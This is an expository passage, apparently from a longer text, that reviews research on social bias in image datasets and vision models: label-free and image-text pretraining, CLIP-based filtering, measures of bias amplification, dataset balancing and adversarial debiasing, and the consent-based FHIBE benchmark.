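To avoid the choices of labellers and collectors, a team could drop the labels and train on whatever pictures people have put on the web. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They trained networks on a billion randomly selected Instagram pictures, "without any data pre-processing or prior assumptions", and reported that these networks were fairer and more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. This is the strongest current case that learning can remove human bias, because the method seems to leave people so few choices.

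Sirotkin (2022) writes in *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases in Self Supervised* that a network trained without labels should escape the biases of the people who assign them, but that the training images may contain social biases of their own. Such training needs so many images that often nobody can check them.

### Two ways to train without labels

Goyal and colleagues used a self-supervised method called SwAV. A program makes two altered views of a picture, for instance by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, and the program compares that list with 16,000 reference lists, called prototypes, which training also adjusts. The pattern of matches is the view's code. The network then has to predict each view's code from the other view:

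error = ℓ(view 1, code of view 2) + ℓ(view 2, code of view 1),

where ℓ is large when the prediction is poor. A balancing step spreads the pictures over the prototypes, because otherwise the network could bring the error down by giving every picture the same code. Contrastive methods, a closely related family, avoid that problem by also pushing the features of different pictures apart.

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from the words found beside a picture. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for the text. The program scales both lists to length 1, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, which gives a similarity s of at most 1. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, describe the error that a successor of CLIP, SigLIP, uses for one picture and one text:

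error = log(1 + e^(z(b − t·s))).

Here z is 1 if the text belongs to the picture and −1 if it belongs to another picture, and the model learns t and b during training. With illustrative values of 10 for t and 5 for b, a picture's own caption with a similarity of 0.8 adds 0.05 to the error, while another picture's caption with the same similarity adds 3.05. Training therefore raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. Afterwards the model can name an object by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of soap" and picking the closest.

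Image-text training does not need hired labellers, but it still relies on captions written by people, who leave out most of what they see.

### Crops that need a single object

Comparing two crops of a picture teaches a network much about objects only if both crops show the same thing. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) pointed out in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that ImageNet pictures usually have one object near the middle, so two random crops will probably show parts of the same object. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table, and training then pushes the network to describe the two in the same way.

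To test this, they trained three networks with the same contrastive method, each on about 118,000 pictures. The table gives mean average precision on PASCAL VOC, first for whole photographs and then for single objects cropped from them.

| Training pictures | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MS COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of MS COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A random tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

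The network trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where it could use the surroundings as a clue, and worst on single objects. The switch from scenes to cut-outs may have hurt it, so Purushwalkam and Gupta also tested the networks on whole photographs that contained either a chair or a table but not both. The network trained on cut-outs still scored higher, 74.9 to 73.6. The margin is small, but that network had far fewer pixels to learn from.

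ImageNet's pictures are tidy partly because workers checked each one against a category and preferred typical examples. Researchers who discard the labels but keep the pictures therefore keep some of the labellers' decisions. Cropping images during training adds another bias. Purushwalkam and Gupta found that contrastive networks handled partly hidden objects better than a network trained on ImageNet's labels, but were worse at handling changes of viewpoint, which cropping does not imitate.

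### Stereotypes without labels

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels. iGPT predicts each pixel in an image from the ones before it, while SimCLRv2 uses contrastive learning. The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories.

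Their version needs four sets of pictures, for example men, women, careers and families. For each picture of a person, the program calculates

s = average similarity to the career pictures − average similarity to the family pictures.

The strength of the association is then

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s over both groups.

If s averages 0.05 for men and −0.01 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.08, then d is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers reshuffled the people between the two groups many times and counted how often this gave a larger difference.

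| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.67 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

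At least one of the networks showed the human bias in 8 of the 15 tests. Steed and Caliskan used a lenient 10% significance threshold, but chance alone would then produce about 3 significant results out of 30, and they found 13. Some individual results are still fragile because several tests had fewer than ten pictures per group.

The test pictures themselves could create an association. If the men wear suits and the office pictures also contain suits, any features that respond to dark cloth will be similar for both. Steed and Caliskan limited this by using several pictures for each word and mostly plain backgrounds. Running the same test on handcrafted features such as HOG would show how much of the association came from training.

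A second experiment depends less on the choice of pictures. The researchers cropped ten artificial portraits below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. It gave the women a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of cases and the men a suit or other work clothes in 42.5%, although ten faces are too few for exact rates. iGPT was trained without ImageNet's labels, so it could have learned the pattern only from how people appear in the photographs.

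### A billion pictures from Instagram

ImageNet is a small collection that people assembled to illustrate nouns, so Steed and Caliskan's results don't show whether more varied pictures would help. Goyal and colleagues' comparison is relevant because they trained the same kind of network in several ways. In one test, they took a photograph of a face, found the most similar face in another collection, and checked whether the two people had the same gender.

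| Training | Women matched correctly | Men matched correctly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24.3 |
| ImageNet without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 30.9 |
| Instagram without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9.4 |
| Instagram without labels, much larger network | 93.9% | 95.8% | 1.9 |

Dropping ImageNet's labels widened the gap. It narrowed when the researchers trained on Instagram pictures instead, and narrowed again when they enlarged the network from 693 million to 10 billion weights. For darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, accuracy rose from 50.3% with label-free ImageNet training to 90.3% with the largest network. Much of the improvement probably came from training on more faces, since Instagram has many pictures of people and ImageNet mostly shows objects.

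Another test gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every network (trained it a little further) on the same labelled part of ImageNet, then counted how often it gave a face a label such as "swine" or "ape". The network originally trained with labels did so for 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 2.3% of darker-skinned women. The one originally trained on ImageNet without labels did so for only 0.2% and 0.1%, as low as the Instagram networks, so the reduction seems to come from training without labels.

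The results on Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs, were more modest. Training on Instagram images instead of labelled ImageNet images raised accuracy from 48.3% to 59.5% for the poorest homes and from 77.9% to 86.0% for the richest. The gap narrowed by three percentage points, to 26.5, and the larger network did not narrow it further. Goyal and colleagues emphasised the relative gains, 23% for the poorest homes and 10% for the richest, which make the same result look better.

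"Uncurated" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers did not select pictures by subject, but they used only public posts from outside the European Union, and Instagram's users had already chosen what to photograph and post. A random sample of Instagram came from 192 countries. Such a sample can be far more varied than ImageNet, but it is not a random sample of what people see.

### How a score decides what to keep

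Image-text collections usually go through a filter, because much of the text beside web pictures is useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines the most common filter, CLIP itself. A program calculates CLIP's similarity score for each picture and its text, and discards the pair if the score is below a threshold. DataComp's threshold kept the top 30% of pairs, and was 0.243 for one version of CLIP. The scores below are invented.

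| Picture | Text beside it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | "Golden retriever at the beach" | 0.31 | Kept |
| Dog on a beach | "IMG_2041" | 0.12 | Discarded |
| Wedding in Hyderabad | "Wedding" | 0.25 | Kept |
| Wedding in Hyderabad | An accurate description in Telugu | 0.17 | Discarded |

The filter is meant to catch pairs like the second. The fourth pair fails because CLIP learned from English text, not because the description is poor. A threshold of 0.28 would also discard the third pair.

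Small differences in average score can exclude many pictures. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06 and 30% of all pairs pass, only about 20% of pairs will pass in a group whose scores average 0.02 lower.

Hong and colleagues ran the filter on 12.8 million pairs from the pool behind DataComp. In a sample of them, 35.5% of the texts were in English, and 48% of the English pairs passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, English must have made up about 57% of those that did, and only about a fifth of the other pairs must have passed. Pairs from websites in Western countries passed more often than those from elsewhere. Stock photographs also passed more often than other images. Texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than texts naming other groups. Among pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% after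 it.

Pictures of people whom the software classed as Black passed most often, followed by those of people it classed as White and then Asian. These groups are a program's guesses, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that CLIP rejected a picture because of who was in it. Some websites have better descriptions than others. The difference between Western and other countries was smaller when the researchers looked only at English texts, which suggests that language explains part of it.

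People chose this filter by a standard that favours some pictures over others. According to Hong and colleagues, the makers of LAION and DataComp judged filters by how well models trained on the filtered pictures did on tests such as ImageNet. A picture could therefore be left out of a billion-picture collection because pictures like it did not help a model recognise ImageNet's categories.

### The cost of English captions

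Many teams go further and keep only pairs with English text. Pouget and colleagues measured the effect of this filter by training SigLIP models on English pairs alone and on pairs from the whole web, with the other languages machine-translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, and every model processed 10 billion pairs.

| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs, translated |
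|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for an MS COCO picture | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. On Dollar Street, its accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 percentage points, versus 27.4 for the worldwide model. A team that tested only on ImageNet and MS COCO would still choose the English-only model, and Pouget and colleagues think this is how the English filter became standard.

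The two goals conflict less than they appear to in the table. When the researchers spent the first five sixths of training on worldwide pairs and the last sixth on English ones, the model matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by about two points on landmarks. Training on the English pairs first gave a worse compromise.

### What a hundred billion pairs changed

Wang and colleagues compared collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, filtered only to remove harmful pictures and personal information. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs hardly helped on the usual tests, with the largest model's error on ImageNet falling from 25.6% to 24.9%. The gains were larger for rare languages and for working out where a photograph was taken.

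Training on more data did not noticeably reduce gender stereotypes. The largest model matched random ImageNet pictures with the word "male" rather than "female" 86.8% of the time after training on 1 billion image-text pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its tendency to link men and women with different jobs, such as manager and secretary, did not weaken either.

Wang and colleagues drew the two smaller collections at random from the largest, so all three had nearly the same proportions, which helps explain both results. Pairs from Telugu web pages make up 0.036% of the total, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest collection and 36 million in the largest. A network can learn much more from 36 million. But if 70% of the managers in the smallest collection are men, about 70% will be men in the largest, and the network only has more evidence for the same association.

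A language's share of the training data stays the same unless someone changes it. When Wang and colleagues raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training pairs, results improved for those languages and fell slightly for the common ones. They say this is consistent with the findings of Meta CLIP 2, a 2025 method for training on image-text pairs from around the world.

### ImageNet inside the newest encoders

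The developers of the best-known label-free encoders have moved away from random images. *DINOv2* (2023) describes starting with 1.2 billion web images and keeping 142 million that were similar to images in existing datasets. A network trained on the full ImageNet measured the similarity. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists ImageNet and a dataset of landmarks among the sources of these "seed" images. The training used no labels, but an image unlike any in the seed datasets was unlikely to be included.

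For the next version, the developers selected 1,689 million pictures from public Instagram posts. *DINOv3* (2025) argues that adding data does not necessarily give a better model, and says that the selection ensures "balanced coverage of all visual concepts" on the web. That is a large claim for pictures from one website. It also requires deciding what counts as a concept and how much of each makes a balance, which is the sort of choice that label-free training was supposed to avoid.

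*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) takes a similar approach, filtering 2 billion web images down to 161 million. About five sixths of those were selected for their similarity to images in open datasets, as measured by a DINOv2 encoder. ImageNet was used to train the network that selected DINOv2's own training images, so it indirectly influenced this selection too.

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises DINOv2 and DINOv3 for selecting training pictures that resemble those in the tests, which may make a model fragile on different pictures. Its researchers preferred what they call minimal curation, but still filtered their web images because product photographs and pages of text dominate the raw web. They trained a first network to reconstruct pictures and then used fewer of the ones it reconstructed easily, which were often product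 shots. They also removed pictures with little variety of colour, to reduce the amount of text. Both rules are much less specific than a list of ImageNet categories, but they still reflect the researchers' view of which pictures are worth learning from.

### Labels, scale or filter

Goyal and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar pictures come closest to separating the effects of labels and scale. They fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photos showing objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The networks in the first four rows have the same design.

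| Training before fine-tuning | Accuracy on ObjectNet | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with labels | 44.1% | |
| The same pictures, without labels | 44.7% | +0.6 |
| The full ImageNet, without labels | 50.0% | +5.3 |
| A billion Instagram pictures, without labels | 54.3% | +4.3 |
| The same pictures, much larger network | 60.2% | +5.9 |

Removing the labels made almost no difference by itself, but it made a larger and more varied collection practical, since nobody could have labelled a billion pictures by hand. Most of the improvement came with the new pictures and the larger network. The table does not show the separate effects of the number of pictures and their variety, because both increased together. Training a network on only a million Instagram pictures would help to separate them.

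Wang and colleagues trained models on three collections of 5 billion pairs each: English pairs selected by CLIP, pairs selected by another program, and English pairs taken at random. CLIP's selection gave the best results on tests such as ImageNet, but both filtered collections did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. Because the collections were the same size, this loss came from what the filters discarded.

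The choice and number of pictures affected accuracy on unfamiliar objects and faces much more than the lack of labels did, and filters account for part of the difference between regions. The clearest benefit of training without human labels was that models labeled people as animals less often. Gendered associations persisted despite label-free training and a hundredfold increase in data, and the filter that Hong and colleagues studied reduced women's share of the pictures.

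## Whether trained systems enlarge the bias in their data and whether it can be corrected

If bias only moved from formulas into data, a trained model should reproduce the associations in its training images, and changing the images should change the model. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on links between gender and everyday objects or activities.

### More women cooking than in the training set

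Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the term bias amplification for predictions that show a stronger association than the training data did. They studied imSitu, a collection whose labels name an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they took the gender that was more common in the training labels and calculated

amplification = that gender's share in the predictions − its share in the training labels.

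In the training pictures, 67% of the cooks were women. On new pictures, which the researchers assumed had the same mix, the model labelled 84% of the cooks as women, an amplification of 17 percentage points. For "serving", women's share rose from 60% to 88%.

The average amplification was much smaller, at 5.0 points for activities in imSitu and 3.6 points for objects in MS COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and it tended to be larger where the training data were already skewed.

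Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions without retraining the model. Their program adjusted the labels for the whole test set together to keep each activity's gender ratio within five percentage points of the ratio in training. The share of cooks labeled as women fell from 84% to 80%. Average bias amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

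### Ovens and keyboards

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, objected that this measure can get the direction of bias wrong when one gender is more common overall. About 71% of the people in the MS COCO test were men, but only 56% of the people pictured with ovens were. Men were therefore less likely than women to appear with an oven. The 2017 measure counted ovens as linked to men because 56% is more than half. When the model strengthened the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

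The measure also doesn't show whether a person's gender changed the predicted object or the object changed the predicted gender. For example, men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The error came from the gender predictions, because the model labeled 78% of the people with real keyboards as men. It actually predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men.

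Wang and Russakovsky therefore measured the two directions separately:

gender to object = P(object predicted, given the gender) − P(object present, given the gender)

object to gender = P(gender predicted, given the object) − P(gender present, given the object).

If 75% of the women in a collection are painting and a model predicts painting for 90% of them, the difference for that pair is 15 points. The metric reverses the sign of the difference for pairs that occur together less often than chance, then averages over all pairs.

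The difference matters when engineers try to fix a model. Wang and Russakovsky trained networks on pictures in which they had covered the people.

| People in the pictures | 2017 measure | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Covered by a noisy mask | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Fully covered | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

Hiding the people increased bias by the 2017 measure. The separate figures suggest that hiding them slightly reduced the influence of gender on the predicted objects, while the network relied more on objects to predict gender. A system that doesn't need to predict gender could avoid this second problem by dropping that output.

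Some of the original amplification came from the model's decision threshold. The 2017 model labelled 75.6% of the people in MS COCO as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the two shares matched, and amplification, by the 2017 measure, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it only to 0.021.

Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that removing amplification only returns a model to the bias already in its training set, so a model with a perfect amplification score can still be biased. Wang and Russakovsky also found that amplification can vary greatly between training runs of equally accurate models, so a single measurement is weak evidence.

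### Easy cues come first

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues created artificial groups to find out when models amplify bias. They randomly divided the categories of standard image collections into two classes, A and B. They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, and controlled how closely inversion was linked to class.

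In one experiment, researchers inverted 20% of the class A pictures and 80% of the class B pictures. A network that ignored the objects and called every inverted picture B would be right 80% of the time. But it would turn an 80% association into a 100% one, amplifying the bias by 20 points.

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a cue that predicts the label in training but isn't what people wanted it to recognise. The cooking result could arise in the same way. If a picture doesn't clearly show who is at the stove, "woman" is the best single guess, because two thirds of the cooks are women. A model that always makes the best guess will then answer "woman" for every unclear picture. This can happen even if no engineer holds the stereotype and all the training labels are correct.

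Hall and colleagues' network amplified the bias most strongly early in training, when it correctly classified the pictures that fitted the pattern but got most of the exceptions wrong. Inversion was easy to detect, so using it was the fastest way to reduce the error. But inversion gave the wrong answer for one picture in five, so the network could improve further only by learning about the objects. Amplification then declined, though it rose slightly near the end of training.

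The researchers checked this explanation by swapping the two tasks. When the network had to detect inversion and the objects defined the groups, it weakened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. They also blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The network reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was much stronger than the class picture.

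Larger networks were more accurate, but mid-sized networks amplified bias the least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks could detect little besides the easy cue, inversion, while large ones could learn the objects and still use inversion to become more confident. Amplification was also lower with very small or very large training sets. Very small sets probably had too few examples for the network to learn the association.

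The claim that bias merely moved into the data can't explain this, because engineers changed the amount of bias through their choice of network size and training time while the data stayed the same. The result fits better with the view that every learner adds its own assumptions. But inversion is a crude stand-in for gender or race, which may be harder to recognise than the activity in a picture. Hall and colleagues also didn't test handcrafted features, and a classifier that used them could take shortcuts too.

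### Counting pictures or reading formulas

There is a good argument that moving bias into data was progress even if none of it disappeared. The makers of local binary patterns (LBP) had to devise a separate measure to account for contrast. A team with a learned system can count the men and women in its pictures of cooks, add pictures to balance them, and retrain with the same program. In the 2012 face-matching experiment, changing only the training faces almost closed the accuracy gap between Black and White people.

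The opposing argument is that a formula is easier to inspect than a network, because people can work out what LBP ignores from its formula but can't do the same by reading millions of weights. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, write that a trained face matcher's decision-making is "not transparent", and that people therefore tend to blame unbalanced training data first.

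Whether balancing a dataset corrects the bias depends largely on whether the network uses the features people can count. For example, balancing the number of male and female cooks in the pictures should remove a network's link between cooking and women if that imbalance is the only cause, but it may do little if the network also uses kitchens, children or camera angles that nobody has labelled.

### Equal numbers of men and women

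In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this by removing pictures until men and women appeared almost equally often with every object or activity. They measured bias by how well a second program could guess a person's gender from the objects or activity listed for the picture. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A model's mistakes change how much its output reveals, so the researchers added random mistakes to human labels until they were as accurate as the model's output, then compared the two. They measured amplification as the difference in how much each revealed. None of the models in the table had to predict gender.

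| Training pictures | Gender guessed from correct labels | From labels with random mistakes | From the model's output | Amplification in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| MS COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues think the models used unlabelled things in the pictures. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may use them to recognise cooking. If children also appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women, even though equal numbers of men and women cook in the training pictures.

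The table shows that balancing worked slightly better than the researchers concluded. In MS COCO, the model's output revealed gender 70.5% of the time before balancing and 63.2% after. The size of the amplification is also uncertain, because the guessing program was given the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no human labels. Scores carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may not come from bias. Balancing also cut the MS COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156 and made the model less accurate.

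Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. One tries to guess gender from the features of the other, which is trained to reduce

task error − λ × the first network's error in guessing gender,

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. Features that reveal gender therefore carry a penalty. This lowered amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 in MS COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 in imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. By the same measure, Zhao and colleagues' 2017 correction had no benefit. It had brought the counts of men and women closer to those in the training data but left the output just as revealing.

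Removing gender information completely may be impossible. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the gender label of people in MS COCO from whole and altered pictures. The AUC was 0.934 with whole pictures, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was still 0.708 when a rectangle hid the person completely, and 0.580 when a simple classifier received only the picture's average red, green and blue values. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were light-skinned and photographed close up.

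One study found that 76.8% of the information removed by an adversarial method came from the scene rather than the person. Some of that information may be needed to recognise objects, since a tennis court is a fair clue that an object is a tennis racket. The study advises researchers to accept that the pictures are gendered and to build and test models with that in mind, instead of trying to make a model blind to gender.

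### Balanced beards

Ozturk and colleagues controlled their training pictures much more tightly. In a large web collection, they found 5,000 men who each had 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair. Every training set contained 12 photographs of each man and the same 60,000 photographs of women, but the sets differed in how many of the men's photographs showed facial hair.

They tested the matchers on photographs of Black and White men taken in controlled conditions. Their score, d′, shows how clearly a matcher separates pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people:

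d′ = difference between the two average similarity scores / typical spread of the scores.

| Photographs of each man in training | White men, both clean-shaven | White men, one with facial hair | White men, both with facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with facial hair | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |
| 6 of each | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| 12 clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |

Training on the balanced set helped most with the hardest pairs, in which only one photograph showed facial hair. But those pairs still scored lowest, and the gap between the best and worst kinds of pairs was slightly larger than after training only on clean-shaven men. This is partly to be expected, because growing a beard changes how a face looks, whatever mix of pictures is used for training.

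More data didn't close the gap either. Scores rose for every kind of pair as training sets grew from 120,000 pictures to 12 million, but unevenly. With the largest set, pairs of bearded Black men scored 11.01 and mixed pairs of White men 7.95. The three larger sets came with ready-made networks, so size may not be the only reason.

A tester's choice of photographs could also reverse the apparent racial gap. With the largest training set, White men scored higher than Black men when both photographs were clean-shaven, but Black men scored higher on the other two kinds of pair.

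Ozturk and colleagues applied a hand-written rule that covered the beard area of clean-shaven training photographs with random pixels, which discouraged the matcher from relying on that part of the face. This worked better than training on the balanced set for three of the six combinations of race and facial hair.

### When nobody knows the bias beforehand

These corrections all target a bias that someone has already identified. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) asked what happens to unidentified biases. They compared seven methods, five of which need labels for the bias in every training picture.

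In the first test, networks classified celebrities' hair as blond or not, and only 0.86% of the training pictures showed blond men. In the second, they identified a handwritten digit in a grid. Seven other properties, such as the background colour and nearby shapes, each matched the digit 70% of the time in training but only at chance level in the test. In the third test, the networks answered questions about ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy for four of the methods, weighting every group equally.

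| Method | Needs bias labels | Hair colour | Digits | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group upweighting makes mistakes on rare groups count for more, and group DRO focuses training on whichever group has the largest error. Both worked well for hair colour, which had only four groups. On the digits, using one property to define the groups reduced the network's reliance on that property but not on the other six. Using all seven didn't help. Seven properties with ten values each have ten million combinations, so most groups would contain few pictures or none.

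The methods that need no bias labels use what researchers know about shortcuts. Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on easy cues, then trains a second with more weight on the pictures the first gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalises very large output scores, so that the network is more likely to keep learning after it finds one useful cue. Each method did well on some of the three tests, but neither was reliably better than ordinary training on all of them.

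Even these two methods relied indirectly on knowing the groups, because Shrestha and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on further pictures with the groups weighted equally. When they changed the weighting, accuracy on blond men varied widely for several methods. For Learning from Failure, the published setting gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else.

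The network's design also had a large effect. An ordinary convolutional network hardly used the digit's position in the grid, even though position was a useful clue in training. Its accuracy differed by 2 to 9 points between digits in their usual places and digits elsewhere. Adding layers that supply coordinates raised the difference to between 11 and 26 points. Convolution's built-in assumption that position doesn't matter protected the ordinary network from a bias in its data.

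Researchers have since tried to find unknown biases in trained networks. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that splits a network's features into concepts and looks for the ones that bias a particular category. The method needs no bias labels and doesn't change the network's weights. Engineers can then suppress the direction in the features that carries the bias. This partly answers the objection that learned features can't be inspected. But someone still has to judge whether a concept is a bias, because long hair, for example, is a poor reason to classify someone as a woman but a good reason to predict "ponytail".

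### What it takes to collect faces with consent

The argument that data can be counted also depends on reliable labels, which most large image collections of people lack. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, built FHIBE to show what better practice would involve. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and is meant for testing systems rather than training them.

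Everyone pictured in FHIBE gave informed consent and can withdraw it later without returning the payment. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants described their hair, pose and surroundings, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, so annotators did not have to guess those three. Annotators then marked faces, bodies and clothing in detail. The researchers painted over bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

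Companies hired for the project supplied 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, and nearly two thirds failed checks on quality, consent or authenticity. Legal work, quality control and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. Collection alone cost about $30 for each picture kept. At that rate, collecting a training set as large as Krizhevsky and colleagues' would cost about $36 million.

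Good pay seems to have led some people to submit photographs of strangers. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, which more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Africa supplied 44.7% of the final FHIBE collection and Europe 4.4%, the reverse of the usual imbalance.

The detailed labels helped explain several gaps. Three face matchers were less accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variation in hairstyle between photographs. Like make-up, this variation could also explain women's lower scores in the 2012 police photographs. A developer might therefore reduce the gap by making the matcher less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces, but Xiang and colleagues did not retrain a matcher to test this.

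Person detectors did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier dataset. For one detector, the difference in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among pictures that showed most of the body, so partly hidden bodies, rather than skin colour itself, probably caused much of the gap. A team with only skin-colour labels might have added more pictures of one group without improving the detection of partly hidden bodies.

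Some of the biases looked more like stereotypes than the effects of missing examples. Given a choice of phrases, CLIP used a gender-neutral description for 69% of the people who use the pronoun "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When the researchers asked BLIP-2, another image-text model, why someone was likeable, its answers included "because she is a woman". FHIBE's pictures are also easier than typical web photographs, with people closer to the camera and nearer the centre, and many systems scored better on it than on older tests. The error rates measured on FHIBE may therefore be lower than those in ordinary use.
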